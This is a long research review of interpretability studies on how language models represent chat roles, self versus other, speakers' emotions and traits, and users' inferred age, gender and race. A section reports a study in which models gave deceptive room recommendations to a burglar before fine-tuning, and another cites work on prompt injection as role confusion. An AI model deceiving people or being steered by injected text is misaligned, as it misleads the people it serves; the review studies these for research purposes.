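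The researchers offer two further arguments against a template effect. First, installation can make a model claim a User message, which contains none of the added formatting. However, the installed values come from an Assistant version with that formatting and may contain traces of it, which weakens this argument. Second, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B carry the index without any added formatting. But neither recognises its own messages, and the seven models that do recognise theirs all have templates that add something before an Assistant message. The template control covers only three of those seven.

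A template can also hide an index. The templates of MiMo-7B-RL, MiMo-VL-7B, Moonlight-16B-A3B and Apertus-8B insert a default System message when a conversation doesn't contain one. The Assistant and User versions therefore begin with the default message, while the System version has the test text in its place. This different context makes the System version more likely to be the odd one out. All four models are among the 12 without an index.

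The result for Qwen3.8-27B also varies between two papers by the same group. *What Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* presents a theory of the index with preliminary data. It reports that User and System are relatively close only in the early layers. In the last layer, R(A) was below 1 for just three of 75 held-out texts. This resembles the result without the reasoning block, so a difference in templates may explain the discrepancy between the papers, but other explanations are possible.

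Those preliminary data show a common offset throughout the model. The average offset for a held-out text had a cosine of 0.98 with the fitted offset in an early layer and 0.87 in the last layer. A model may therefore have an own-role offset even if it fails the distance criterion, because User and System can move apart in other directions while the Assistant remains displaced in a consistent direction.

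The order of messages also matters. Gemma-4-31B has no index in the main test, but when the user speaks first, it has one at the start of the reply in 40 of its 60 layers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has an index at the start of the reply in every layer, but never on the message itself. Activations at the start of the reply also help determine the next words, so some of the difference may reflect what the model is about to write.

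The sample covers 14 developers and models with 7 billion to 320 billion parameters, but no closed models. Models from Chinese developers received the texts in Chinese and the others received them in English, so differences between the two groups could come from either the language or the developer. Each text is a short, impersonal description, so the researchers did not test how a self-index behaves in long conversations or in messages full of "I" and "you". They also did not run the recognition edits on models that have a self-index but do not recognise their messages.

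### Assigned role and actual authorship

None of the models wrote the 150 texts, so a model that answers "you" to the authorship question is correct according to the chat format but wrong about who actually wrote the text. The self-index therefore marks an assigned role and is not evidence that a model recognises its own writing. A difference between activations also does not show that there is any experience of being the author, a question that the researchers' theoretical paper leaves open too.

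A text's wording, as well as its role tag, can affect the role a model represents it as having. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on identical texts placed in different role tags and found that other cues in a text also shift its represented role.

Separating role from authorship requires varying both. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers to 20 prompts and answers from four other models. They presented each answer as an Assistant message, as a User message and without a chat format. At every token they measured the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when a few possible next tokens have most of the probability.

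In all three formats, the model was more confident when reading its own text than other models' text, and it was more confident still when the text was in an Assistant message. Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect can't come only from one model writing more predictable text. The base version of Llama, which has no chat training, showed almost no difference in confidence between its chat version's answers and other models' answers.

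Training may establish the link to role before a more general sensitivity to authorship. OLMo-3-32B has public checkpoints from successive stages of training. After the first stage of chat training, the model was more confident on its own text only in Assistant messages. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to the other formats. Li and colleagues propose this kind of comparison for their own conjecture, though theirs would concern the self-index rather than the entropy of predictions.

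G. and Lindsey also found a geometric difference between a model's activations on its own replies and on another model's. They grouped activations by how surprising the latest token was and calculated a centroid for each level of surprise. The centroids formed an ordered curve. With the chat format held fixed, the curve for the model's own replies and the curve for the other model's replies lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces. In an initial comparison between a base model on web text and a chat model on its own text, the average cosine between matching centroids was close to zero, as it would be for random directions. Both curves track the same quantity, so a single common direction for surprise would have produced high cosines.

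A model can be more confident about its own text without being able to identify it. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below a 90 percent baseline when asked whether they had written a text, and they performed close to chance when asked which of ten models had written it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed and cites one study in which models simply chose the answer they considered best.

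*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found that the model has a limited ability to recognise text it actually wrote. When it judged one text at a time, it distinguished its own writing from human writing with 52 to 66 percent accuracy on four datasets, while the base model performed at chance. When it compared two texts, making them the same length removed or greatly reduced its ability to tell its own text from other models' text. It may therefore recognise the style of chatbots more than its own.

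One study used 290 pairs of texts that the model had classified correctly to find a difference-of-means direction for claiming authorship. Before testing it, the researchers removed the component associated with choosing words such as "I" and "my" over "he" and "she", so that steering would not just make a first-person answer more likely. Adding the direction in the middle layers made the model claim to have written any text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any text. Removing the direction reduced the rate at which the model claimed authorship from about 50 percent to under 30 percent.

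This direction carries information about style, which the self-index comparison holds constant. The texts furthest along the direction were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. The self-index instead separates identical descriptions by their role in the chat. Both can make a model say that it wrote something.

Even when models judge who actually wrote a text, they don't always use the same information. G. and Lindsey instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in advance to answer a question and then report whether someone else had supplied the start of its answer. When they asked it to think of a food and inserted "Haggis is" as the start of its answer, it usually reported the insertion. They then replaced the information that attention draws from the user's request with information from a request specifically about haggis, and the model stopped reporting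 the insertion. The part of this change in the directions for entropy and surprise had no effect, and the rest reproduced the full effect, so the model's report depended on whether the words fitted the request rather than on how surprising they were.

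## The same trait in oneself and in another

A model has to identify whom a message describes, as well as whether it came from the User or the Assistant. If a user writes "I am afraid", "You are afraid" or "Alice is afraid", the fear belongs to the user, the model or Alice, respectively. The activations for all three could share one direction for fear, or each owner could have a separate one. Experiments with emotions and character traits suggest that models instead use one direction while the text is about the frightened person and another after it moves on to someone else, regardless of who the two people are.

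### Fixed and relative slots

A slot here is a set of directions, one for each trait. A chat model might use absolute coding, with one slot for the user's traits and another for its own. Or it might use relative coding, with one slot for the current speaker's traits and another for the other participant's, so that the user and the model swap slots whenever the turn changes.

| Whose fear | Coding | Slot during a User message | Slot during an Assistant message |
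|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | Absolute | User | User |
| The user's | Relative | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The model's | Absolute | Model | Model |
| The model's | Relative | Other speaker | Present speaker |

To tell which coding a model uses, an experimenter needs a direction for fear from each of the four combinations of owner (user or model) and turn (User or Assistant). User messages alone are not enough, because both codings predict that the user's fear and the model's fear have different directions in them. Under absolute coding, the direction for the user's fear should be similar in both turns. Under relative coding, the direction for the user's fear in a User message should resemble the one for the model's fear in an Assistant message. If all four directions are similar, the model has one direction for fear and must encode whose fear it is in some other way.

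Relative slots correspond to the words "I" and "you", which refer to the current speaker and the other speaker, while absolute slots correspond to the participants those words refer to.

### An early measure of self and other

The first attempts to compare a model's activations for itself and for others used a single distance. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, wanted to make models less deceptive by bringing the two sets of activations closer together. In one prompt of each pair, "you" intend to steal an object and have to recommend a room to "yourself". In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the recommendation goes to Bob. The distance is the mean squared error

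D = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

where a and b are the outputs of one attention layer for the two prompts and N is the number of values compared. The researchers fine-tuned three models to reduce D, then tested whether the models would send a burglar to the room with the cheap object instead of the expensive one. The rate of such deceptive answers fell from 74 to 17 percent in Mistral-7B, from 100 to 9 percent in Gemma-2-27B and from 100 to 3 percent in CalmeRys-78B.

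The study is better evidence about a training method than about geometry. Besides describing different people's plans, the paired prompts differ in whether they use a pronoun or a name, in grammatical person (second or third), and in verb form ("intend" or "intends"). D combines the effects of all these differences. Even two prompts that differed only in the names "Bob" and "Oliver" would give a distance above zero, and without that baseline nobody can tell how much of D has to do with the self. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models to answer questions about Bob as they would answer the same questions about themselves, whatever happened to their representation of the two. The models could still tell themselves and Bob apart, since they correctly said where Bob thought an object was at least 95 percent of the time.

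### The emotions of two speakers

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic measured all four combinations of owner and turn in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions to get a vector. The stories mix first- and third-person narration, so the vectors don't depend on either form alone.

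For the question about speakers, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and chose each speaker's emotion at random. Without random choice, if frightened humans always talked to calm assistants, a vector for the human's fear would also contain the assistant's calm. The researchers then calculated four vectors for each emotion: two for the human's emotion and two for the assistant's, with one of each pair calculated from the human's turns and the other from the assistant's turns.

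The results fit relative coding. The vector for the assistant's emotion during its own turns closely resembled the vector for the human's emotion during the human's turns, and the two vectors for the other speaker's emotion also resembled each other. Present-speaker and other-speaker vectors from the same turns were nearly orthogonal on average. For "afraid", their cosine was 0.205, which is far above chance for random directions in thousands of dimensions but only about two standard deviations from zero if the vectors vary in 100 effective dimensions.

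When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got very similar vectors. They found no representations reserved for the user or for Claude, though they acknowledge that they may have missed some specific to the Assistant. Two emotions with similar present-speaker vectors also tend to have similar other-speaker vectors.

Steering suggests that the other-speaker vectors can make Claude respond as if the user felt the emotion. The researchers gave Claude the greeting "Hi, Claude." and added one vector at a time. With the present-speaker vector for "afraid", Claude wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the other-speaker vector for "afraid", it told the user "You're safe." The other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology, and the one for "nervous" produced reassurance. The result was less clear for "surprised", where the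 other-speaker vector made Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

These replies leave open whether an other-speaker vector represents someone else's fear or the reassurance that usually follows it. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the other-speaker vectors for six emotions and all 171 present-speaker vectors. "Sorry" (0.355), "guilty" (0.338) and "docile" (0.332) were closest to the other speaker's anger, and "valiant" (0.268) was closest to the other speaker's fear. The largest of 171 random cosines in 100 effective dimensions would be about 0.27, so the link between anger and apology is more convincing than the one between fear and bravery. The vectors nearest to the other speaker's happiness were "astonished" and "disgusted", which are not obvious reactions to it. "Sorry" accounts for only 13 percent of the squared length of the other-speaker anger vector,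 so an apology can't be all that the vector represents.

The two slots might instead distinguish the current passage from the previous one. A speaker's own emotion shows in the current turn, while the other speaker's emotion showed in an earlier turn, so speakers would matter only because they take turns.

Another of the study's tests favours this reading. The researchers wrote 16 passages in which two people have different emotions, each followed by a sentence that refers to both people again. When the text referred back to a calm friend as "her", the ordinary vector for "calm" rose in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The vector that tracks a speaker's own calm thus also tracks the calm of someone the speaker mentions. "I am afraid" and "Alice is afraid" appear to share a direction while the text is about the person who is afraid. "You are afraid"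 should share it too, but a clean test would compare all three sentences from the same speaker.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that would show a character's emotion at all times, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on five kinds of dialogue, and it identified the right one of 15 emotions in 39 to 83 percent of test cases, depending on the kind, against 7 percent by chance. But the ordinary documents it responded to most strongly contained little discernible emotion, so they concluded that it had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues. If Claude tracks a lasting emotional state, it may do so by using attention to look up earlier words when needed.

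### Two characters at one token

In the Claude study, the researchers chose in advance which turns and speakers to compare. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) instead used a probe that could learn the slots from the data. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character. Every description implies one of 15 traits, such as brave, patient or organised. They took the activation at the end of each sentence and trained the probe to identify the traits of all the characters described so far.

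An ordinary probe has one set of weights for each trait. The multi-slot probe has several, and for character e it predicts the trait by

p = softmax(Σₖ αₖ Wₖᵀh), with α = softmax(Rₑᵀh)

Here h is the activation, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each Wₖ is a slot, a linear classifier for all 15 traits, and all characters share the same slots. Each character has its own weights, Rₑ, which determine how much each slot counts at the current token. Training does not specify what a slot should be for.

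The probe identified 30 percent of the traits on held-out prompts with one slot, 47 percent with two and 56 percent with four, averaged over all characters and positions. Random guessing would identify 7 percent. One slot specialised in the character the text was currently describing and another in the character just before. Traits of earlier characters were harder to identify, except those of the first character in the list.

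The probe's weights for the current-entity and prior-entity slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so it reads the same trait from largely different directions depending on which entity has it. The patterns of similarity among traits also differed between the slots, with a correlation of 0.34. In Claude, the corresponding patterns for emotions matched closely. Different methods may explain some of this discrepancy, because Sofroniew and colleagues compared averages while Bogdan and Lindsey compared probe weights, which also depend on how a probe cancels noise.

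A chat version of the experiment tested whether each slot belongs to either the user or the assistant. The two took turns describing characters, and the same current and prior slots appeared. Another slot held older characters described by whichever role was speaking, so it held the assistant's characters during the assistant's turns and the user's during the user's turns. A slot reserved for the user's characters would have been in use during both roles' turns. The user's characters were somewhat easier to identify in later turns than the assistant's, but they occupied the same slots.

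Bogdan and Lindsey then replaced one character with the assistant and another with the user. The assistant's message now began "Me: I wake at dawn without alarms", with "Me" and "I" replacing a name and "they". This is one of the few experiments to change a description from third to first person, and the change had no detectable effect on the slots or the probe's accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct didn't treat self-descriptions differently either. However, an AI model doesn't wake at dawn, and the opening message had invited both sides to play a game of describing characters or themselves. The models may have processed "Me" as one more invented character, so descriptions that are true of the model would be a harder test.

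### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can find Alice's trait in the activations for Bob, but the model may never retrieve it from there. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." They replaced the activations for some characters with those from a list in which other characters had swapped places or traits, and observed how the model's answer changed.

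For the question "Who came after Alice?", the replacement activations came from a list in which Alice came just before David. Changing only the activations at Bob and David moved the model's answer from Bob towards David, so the model uses the information about Alice that Bob's tokens carry. But when the question was the name of the tall character, or whether anyone was tall, changing the tokens after Alice's had virtually no effect, while changing Alice's own tokens altered the answer. A probe could have decoded both answers from Bob's tokens, but the model used Alice's.

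The prior-entity slot also helps the model compare neighbours. The researchers asked the model whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits. When they added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool", the model became more likely to report a conflict. This effect appeared when they changed the input to the feed-forward networks, which combine information at a single token, but not when they changed what later tokens could retrieve through attention.

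Some sentences require two such pairings at one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" completes both statements. Qwen3-32B was barely above chance when asked who did what, and several much larger models often made mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when separate sentences stated the same facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best with the combined form, so they may track several people in ways that can't be seen from the slots in Qwen3-32B.

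These results affect how to interpret an other-speaker vector. If a probe detects the user's fear during the Assistant's reply, the model might use that information directly, or it might ignore it and attend back to the user's message. The steering results from Claude show that adding the vector can change a reply, but not how much Claude normally relies on the vector.

### Order that looks like person

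A direction that seems to separate two people may instead separate the first fact in a text from the second. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and compared their activations just before the answer when the question was about Alice and when it was about Bob. The average difference between the two kept its direction when Zhou used new names, but reversed when Bob's fact came first. The cosines between the vectors for the two orders were −0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.82 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B.

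Zhou proposes that each activation is roughly

h = c + aₚ

where c depends on the list and aₚ is an address for the fact in position p. Addresses estimated from other lists explained 66, 29 and 49 percent of the variation between questions in the three models. Averages for each person explained none of it, but that comparison is weaker than it looks because the test lists contained new people. Within a single set of names, knowing the person explained at most another 10 percent.

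A better test separates the order of names from the order of facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 percent of such cases, the activation for a question about the later person was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position. The addresses also affect the models' answers. Adding the vector from one address to another made the models answer with the intended fact from a new list in 84, 54 and 36 percent of cases. Random vectors almost never did.

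Zhou's results come from simple lists and concern the moment before an answer. In early layers, the named person does determine the activation. Training can also change this balance. After 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B represented questions as if by person, and by 42 billion tokens it had switched to order.

A study of grammatical person could easily make this mistake. If every passage says "I am tired and she is hungry", a direction that separates questions about "me" from questions about "her" may reflect only which clause came first. Reversing the clauses in half the passages would expose the error. Order alone can't explain the match between the human's and the assistant's present-speaker vectors, because the human always spoke first. But the prior-entity slot does depend on order, since by definition it holds whoever came before.

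### Harm to the model and harm to the user

A direction that responds to the model's own pain and not to anyone else's would be good evidence for a self slot. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for one in 25 open-weight models. They took the average activation for sentences about pain and subtracted the average for control sentences, which included sentences about fear and other negative emotions. They then removed the directions along which the controls varied most. First-person sentences about pain scored +0.84 on the resulting axis and third-person ones −0.07, in standard deviations of the first-person set. Part of this drop may be due to the pronoun, as with Ferrara's control sentences. The drop is probably not due to word meanings alone, since the third-person sentences scored about the same as the first-person ones or higher in three of four sets of static word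 vectors.

The main test of self-relevance used 420 short conversations. In some the user insults, rejects or threatens the model, in others the user describes their own suffering, and the rest are neutral. Tagliabue and colleagues measured the activation at the point where the model would begin its reply. The table gives the average scores, in standard deviations, for these conversations and for 60 kind remarks added as a control.

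| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| The user's suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| Kind remarks to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 |

Harm to the model scored higher on the pain axis than the user's suffering in all 25 models, while the user's suffering scored higher on the fear and negative emotion axes on average. Grammatical person is a confound, because the harmful messages use "you" and the suffering users say "I". The kind remarks also use "you", and they scored 0.32 above the neutral conversations, compared with 0.78 for harm. Up to two-fifths of the rise for harm could therefore come from simply addressing the model.

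In a closer comparison, Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote insults such as "You're an idiot" as "I'm an idiot", changing as little else as possible. The average pain score for insults fell from +0.58 to +0.12. The drop was about half of the score's original rise above neutral. The wording therefore explains some of the effect, and the rest depends on whom the insult targets or on the pronoun. As with the four chat cells, a comparison within one role can't separate the effect of the target from that of the pronoun.

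The researchers then swapped the roles, giving the assistant all of the user's lines, so that the insults kept the same pronoun but were aimed at the user. They measured the activation just before the user's reply. If the axis tracked harm to the model itself, these insults should have scored low. They scored +0.46, almost the same as before, and the other speaker's suffering scored −0.52. The identity assigned to the insulted speaker also made little difference, with harm scoring between +0.57 and +0.60 across nine identities, including Claude, Marie Curie and a talking teapot.

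The axis thus behaves like a direction for whoever is about to speak. Tagliabue and colleagues concede that measuring at the start of the reply can't separate the model's own pain from that of the next speaker. They also describe the tests with assigned characters as exploratory, because a model may not adopt an identity just because a prompt gives it one. Part of the response may be specific to AI, since threats such as shutdown scored slightly lower (by about 0.09) when the model had a human or object identity, although only in 16 of the 25 models.

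The emotion the next speaker is likely to express could explain much of the pattern. An insulted speaker may sound hurt, while someone answering a user in pain is more likely to sound caring. In Claude, emotion vectors measured just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with those measured during the reply, compared with 0.59 for those measured at the end of the user's message. The low pain score for a suffering user therefore doesn't mean a model fails to represent the user's pain. An other-speaker vector for pain, built from dialogues like those of Sofroniew and colleagues, might detect it.

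### A self-index without a self slot

The absence of a self slot may seem to contradict the self-index that Li and colleagues found in about half of their models. But the self-index concerns the source of a message, while a self slot would concern the owner of a trait. In simplified form, an activation can contain both kinds of information:

h = c + a u + v(x) + w(y)

As before, c is the content and a u is the own-role offset, which is zero in a User message. The vector v(x) encodes the present speaker's trait x, and w(y) encodes the other speaker's trait y. For each trait, a self slot would require an additional vector that appears only when the trait is the model's own. There is no self slot here because the functions v and w are the same in both roles, though u still distinguishes Assistant messages from User messages.

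Neither kind of experiment can detect what the other measures. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions, which removes u along with everything else the emotions share. Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe has to distinguish 15 traits, and an offset common to all of them doesn't help with that. Li and colleagues used impersonal descriptions that give nobody a trait, so they couldn't have found a self slot.

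A model with this structure could still identify who is afraid. In an Assistant message the other speaker is the user, so later layers only have to combine w(afraid), which represents "the other speaker is afraid", with u, the offset for the model's own role. An experimenter could test this by removing u from an Assistant message and leaving w(afraid) in place. The activations would then resemble those of a User message, where the other speaker is the model, so the model should name itself as the one who is afraid.

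## Age, gender and other attributes of the speaker

Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes that identified the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of simulated users from a chat model's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) found that a simple classifier does about as well using only the words of the same conversations. Other experiments give better evidence that models form assumptions about their users, but don't fully separate those assumptions from the topics that suggest them.

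English pronouns and verb forms mark grammatical person but not age, so unless users state their age, a model has to infer it from clues such as vocabulary, interests and the events they mention. A speaker's attributes also stay the same whichever pronouns the speaker uses. A woman of seventy is seventy whether she writes "I am tired", "You are wrong" or "List three easy walks near Vienna", which has no pronoun. All three messages should therefore score similarly on a direction for age, while the first two should score differently on a direction for grammatical person. The contrast is less sharp for gender in Polish, where a past-tense verb can mark both person and the writer's gender.

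### The 2024 probes

Chen and colleagues wanted to build a dashboard that would show users what a chatbot assumed about them and let them change those assumptions. They worked with Llama-2-Chat-13B and synthetic conversations, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with a given attribute. The released data contain 2,900 to 4,500 conversations for each attribute.

They trained two kinds of linear probe. For a reading probe, they added a prompt about the user after the conversation and took the activations there. For age, the prompt was "I think the age of this user is". Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) later adopted this wording in *Reading Between the Prompts*. A control probe uses the activations at the end of the user's message, without the added prompt. The control probes were slightly less accurate, at 0.91 to 0.96. The added prompt encourages the model to infer the user's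 age at that point, so a reading probe may succeed even if the model doesn't keep track of age during an ordinary chat.

The control probes were also used to steer the model. Steering multiplies a probe's weights for the chosen group by a constant and adds the result to the activations in some layers. This let dashboard users change the group the model assigned them to, and so influence its replies.

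### How much the words give away

To calculate a text floor for each attribute, Garg counted the words, pairs of adjacent words and strings of two to four characters in each conversation, giving less weight to those that occur in many conversations. He trained classifiers on these weighted counts from four-fifths of the conversations and tested them on the rest. A linear classifier worked best for all four attributes.

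| Attribute | Chance | Reading probe | Control probe | Text floor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |

Every reading probe scores within the interval for its floor, and every control probe scores below its floor. The simulated users' own writing contains the clues, since a classifier given only their turns still scores 0.91 to 0.98. Some of these clues come from the style of the model that simulated the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, it scored 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on conversations from both models, so the probes could also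 have relied on each model's style.

To express how much a probe adds to the floor, Garg divides its lead by the headroom, which is the gap between the floor F and the ceiling C:

U = (A − F) / (C − F)

Here A is the probe's accuracy, and the ceiling is the highest accuracy that any method could reach from the full conversation. Nobody knows that figure for these data, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender,

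U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

or 0.27 with unrounded figures. The probe appears to recover about a quarter of what the word classifier misses, but this estimate is very uncertain. Moving the floor from one end of its interval to the other changes U from 0.45 to 0. If some conversations contain no reliable clue and the true ceiling is 0.96, U is 0.5. For education, where the probe is about one point below the floor, U is −0.24. With so little headroom, Garg relies on the raw comparison instead.

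These probe accuracies cannot establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. The simulated users wrote in a way that would reveal their attribute, so the probes could be almost equally accurate whether the model represented the user as old or represented only the topic of pensions.

Probes can score well above the text floor when the test examples are worded differently from the training examples. Garg applied the same method to probes for whether a statement is true. A word classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50, or chance, on negated statements about translations, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

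### Whether steering answers the objection

Steering tests the model's behaviour rather than a probe's accuracy, but successful steering doesn't show that a direction represents the user's age. If adding a direction changes the replies, later layers must respond to it, but they would also respond to a direction for the topics that older people tend to bring up. Suppose that the age probe had learned to detect mentions of pensions and grandchildren. Adding its weights to the activations might make the model recommend a gentle coach tour, just as adding a direction for old age might.

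A more specific test is to question the model about the user after the edit. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* for 13 attributes in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They use multiple-choice questions to measure what a model believes about the user in a conversation, which may be false. They then train two linear maps so that a copy of the model that isn't given the conversation gives the same answers as the original. The first map compresses the original's activation at the end of the conversation to 128 numbers, and the second turns these numbers into a vector that is added to the copy's activations.

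The researchers change a belief by adding the difference between two class centroids in this smaller space, such as those for male and female users. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78 percent of the answers about the target attribute. Adding the difference of means in the full activations flipped 21 percent, and adding a random direction flipped 13 percent. In the other two models, edits in the smaller space outperformed edits in the full activations by less, 23 and 13 percentage points.

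This goes further than a changed recommendation, since the answers are about the user. However, the edits in Llama also flipped an average of 37 percent of the answers about the other 12 attributes. The attributes may be linked in the model, so that changing the user's gender also changes the income it infers, or the edits may shift a whole set of associated topics. The 78 percent figure is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained the maps on the same kind of questions and reported the best of several steering strengths.

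### Stereotypes without a stated identity

In implicit personalisation, a model adapts its replies to attributes that the user hasn't stated. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that the 2024 data cannot isolate the effect of stereotypes on this adaptation, because the simulated users conveyed their attributes mostly through stereotypes. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, the user greets the model, sometimes adding a statement such as "I am a 16-year-old", and then makes six requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items are either neutral or stereotypical of some group, which can differ from the one the user has stated.

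The researchers trained their probes only on the greetings, with an extra class for greetings that give no information. The training data therefore had no examples linking miso soup to Asian users, so if a probe predicts "Asian" after questions about miso soup, the link must come from the language model. A word classifier trained on the same greetings would have almost no basis for making that prediction, so this design largely avoids the problem that Garg found.

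In Gemma-2-9B, the probe predicted "Asian" after 98.8 percent of conversations with stereotypically Asian items and 7.4 percent of neutral ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 24.6 percent and zero. When the user asked about the attribute directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers, but they sometimes revealed the assumption indirectly. After one conversation with stereotypically Asian items, the user asked Llama for a story about themselves at a festival of their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

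Stating an attribute reduced the effect of stereotypes but didn't always remove it. For white and non-binary users whose interests suggested another group, the probe in Gemma predicted the suggested group more often than the stated one. In Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations. With neutral topics, a stated attribute mostly persisted through all six requests, although the probe's accuracy for age in OLMo-2-7B fell to 67 percent. A model should also revise the attribute if someone else starts typing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post about Llama-3.2-3B, reports that age representations changed immediately if the text explicitly mentioned a new user, and within one or two turns otherwise.

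The template results show that a model associates a conversation with a group, but not necessarily that it assigns the user to that group. For example, after several questions about miso soup, the activations might contain "Asian" because the dish is Japanese. The researchers also measured the activations after inserting "I think the race of this user is", which prompts the model to name a race.

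Their steering results suggest that the probe's direction partly promotes the group's name itself. When they steered towards the group the user had stated, it became the most probable completion of this sentence in more than 77 percent of conversations, despite the conflicting stereotypes. But as they increased the steering strength, the answers mentioned the group more and more, until they consisted only of its name. When the user had not stated a group, steering towards "no information" generally failed to suppress stereotypes, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

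### Explicit statements and natural conversations

Probes trained on explicit statements may also miss how a model represents what it has inferred gradually. Holmov and colleagues put sentences revealing an attribute before ordinary task requests and trained probes on the activations. In Llama, the probes' macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights all classes equally, was 0.99 on new examples of this kind but 0.43 on attributes the model had inferred from natural conversations. In the other two models, it fell from 0.98 to about 0.4.

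Probes trained on the natural conversations reached only 0.70 there in Llama, so 0.43 is a smaller drop than it first appears. The two tests also use different labels, one recording what the text states and the other what the model infers. The drop might mean that stated and inferred attributes have partly different directions, or just that the probes had learned the wording of the added sentences. Neplenbroek and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because the model's probabilities for completing the inserted sentence, which don't depend on a probe, also shifted towards stereotyped groups.

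Holmov and colleagues found that the user vectors in their 128-dimensional space lie close to a common centroid, with an average cosine of 0.89 to 0.92. They interpret this centroid as the model's default user, which their probes classify as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with little confidence. Activations normally share a large common component, and some of it may reflect the chat format rather than a typical user. After centring, the vectors for the same conversations had a similar arrangement in all three models, with an average alignment of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a chance level of 0.01. But all three models were given the same texts, so a shared arrangement of topics could also produce this result.

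### Matched conversations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, linked these differences in activations to recommendations. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations with the same sequence of topics in the assistant's turns. In one version, each of the user's five turns contained a cue, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, while the other version had neutral phrases instead. Both ended with the same request for five films. The researchers compared the activations at the last token of that request by

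s = |h(cued) − h(neutral)| / |h(request alone)|

and correlated s with the change in the recommended films. Across nine groups and five models, the correlation reached up to 0.87. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, and cues associated with white users changed them in none.

The correlation doesn't show what the difference in activations represents, because a large change just before a reply will usually alter the reply, whatever caused it. Yan and colleagues therefore averaged the differences for each attribute to get a direction, then subtracted five times the activation's component along that direction during generation. This reverses the component and makes it four times as large. In Qwen3-8B, the edit reduced the share of films associated with the cued race by 0.128 in one set of conversations and 0.092 in another, or roughly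 half a film per list of five. The same edit along a random direction had almost no effect.

The directions were often not specific to one attribute. The researchers tested them on conversations with cues for two attributes, in 18 combinations of model, pair of attributes and target. Films associated with the target attribute became significantly rarer in seven combinations, but films associated with the other attribute stayed unaffected in only three of those seven. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between a model representing the user's group and a model continuing the topic. For example, a model may recommend films about Black culture to someone who has mentioned Kwanzaa because it is staying on the subject, without assuming anything about the user.

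### Data that would separate an attribute from its wording

To separate the two, the same words have to appear with different attributes. Suppose a user pastes in a letter whose contents suggest either an old or a young writer, and introduces it with "I wrote this letter" or "My neighbour wrote this letter". The letter is evidence of the user's age only in the first case. If x is the activation's position along a candidate direction for age, the quantity to measure is

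(x(old, I) − x(young, I)) − (x(old, neighbour) − x(young, neighbour))

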